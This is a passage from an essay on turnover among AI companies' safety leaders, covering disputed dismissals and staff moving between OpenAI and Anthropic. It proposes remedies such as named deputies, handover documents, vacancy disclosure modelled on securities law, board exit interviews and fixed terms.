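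Dismissals are harder to interpret because each side has a reason to give an account that favors it. In early 2026 OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, a senior safety executive who had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT. CNN, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI accused her of discriminating against a male employee and denied that the firing was connected to issues she had raised. Beiermeister called the accusation "absolutely false". Without the company's evidence, outsiders should probably change their view of OpenAI's safety very little.

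### When leaders take their knowledge elsewhere

A departure that hurts one company may help another. According to Obsolete, John Schulman left OpenAI for Anthropic in August 2024 and moved to Thinking Machines Lab the following February. Scandinaro went from Anthropic to OpenAI. A leader who has learned that a popular test for biological risk gives misleading results can stop a second company from relying on it. This benefits the public, because a dangerous model is equally dangerous whichever company built it.

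Some knowledge can spread between companies without staff moving. Williams and Freund count 11 companies that adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's, which those companies could do by reading Anthropic's framework. The knowledge that spreads only when people move is mostly unwritten, and confidentiality agreements cover much of it.

Another risk is that worried staff mostly move to the company they trust most, which would make that company's safety team slightly better and the others much worse. Chang noted that several former OpenAI staff had already joined Anthropic by July 2026. Moving from a careful company to a careless one would help the public most, but it's the move worried staff are least likely to want. Scandinaro made the best-known move of this kind, and he was out of the post within seven months.

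### Making turnover less costly

A named deputy would stop a post from standing empty. The deputy needs the leader's powers from the first day, including any veto, or the company could weaken the role by being slow to recruit. British banks can cover an unexpected absence for up to 12 weeks without the regulator's approval. A similar limit for OpenAI's head of preparedness would have run out in June 2025. A deputy is less useful when the leader resigns in protest, because the deputy may well leave too.

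A handover document should list every public promise with its date, the known weaknesses of each test, and any unresolved objections. The leader has to keep it up to date while in the job, since someone who is fired won't write one afterward. Anthropic published something close to this when Kaplan took over. It was a review of the first year that admitted to small lapses, such as finishing a set of evaluations three days late. Anthropic's current policy also requires it to share unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, so less of what the officer knows is lost when the officer leaves.

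The easiest remedy would be for companies to disclose vacancies, for example by announcing within a week that a safety post is empty and who is covering it. American securities law already has a good model for disclosing why someone left. When a director of a listed company resigns over a disagreement, the company must describe the disagreement within four business days and publish any letter the director sent about it. The company must also announce the departure of certain top officers, but a head of safety usually isn't one of them. Extending the rule on disagreements to safety leaders would give outsiders the information that best distinguishes resignations in protest from other departures. People who resign because of illness or a sick parent could still keep that private.

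The board could hold exit interviews, without any executives present, with departing staff who don't write letters. Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune in 2024 that OpenAI's safety staff were "sort of individually giving up" rather than leaving as a coordinated group. People who give up one at a time rarely make a formal complaint, so a board might learn of the pattern only by asking each of them. They may still hold back if they own shares in the company or want a reference, and directors would have to compare answers over several years to learn much.

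Fixed terms provide job security and also make early departures easier to notice. If a leader with a three-year term leaves after 14 months, that calls for an explanation in a way that leaving at the end of the term does not. The term has to be long enough, though. OpenAI told Obsolete that the one-year rotation of its Safety Advisory Group's leadership balances "continuity of knowledge and expertise" with "fresh and timely perspectives". If a new chair needs six months to become fully effective, half of each one-year term is spent learning the job.

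A company can get around all of these measures by abolishing the post. Anthropic's policy commits it to maintaining a Responsible Scaling Officer, so the board would have to approve a policy change to remove the post. The company also commissions an outside check on its procedures about once a year. The policy names no deputy, sets no term and doesn't require notice of a vacancy. OpenAI has no known rule requiring it to have a head of preparedness.
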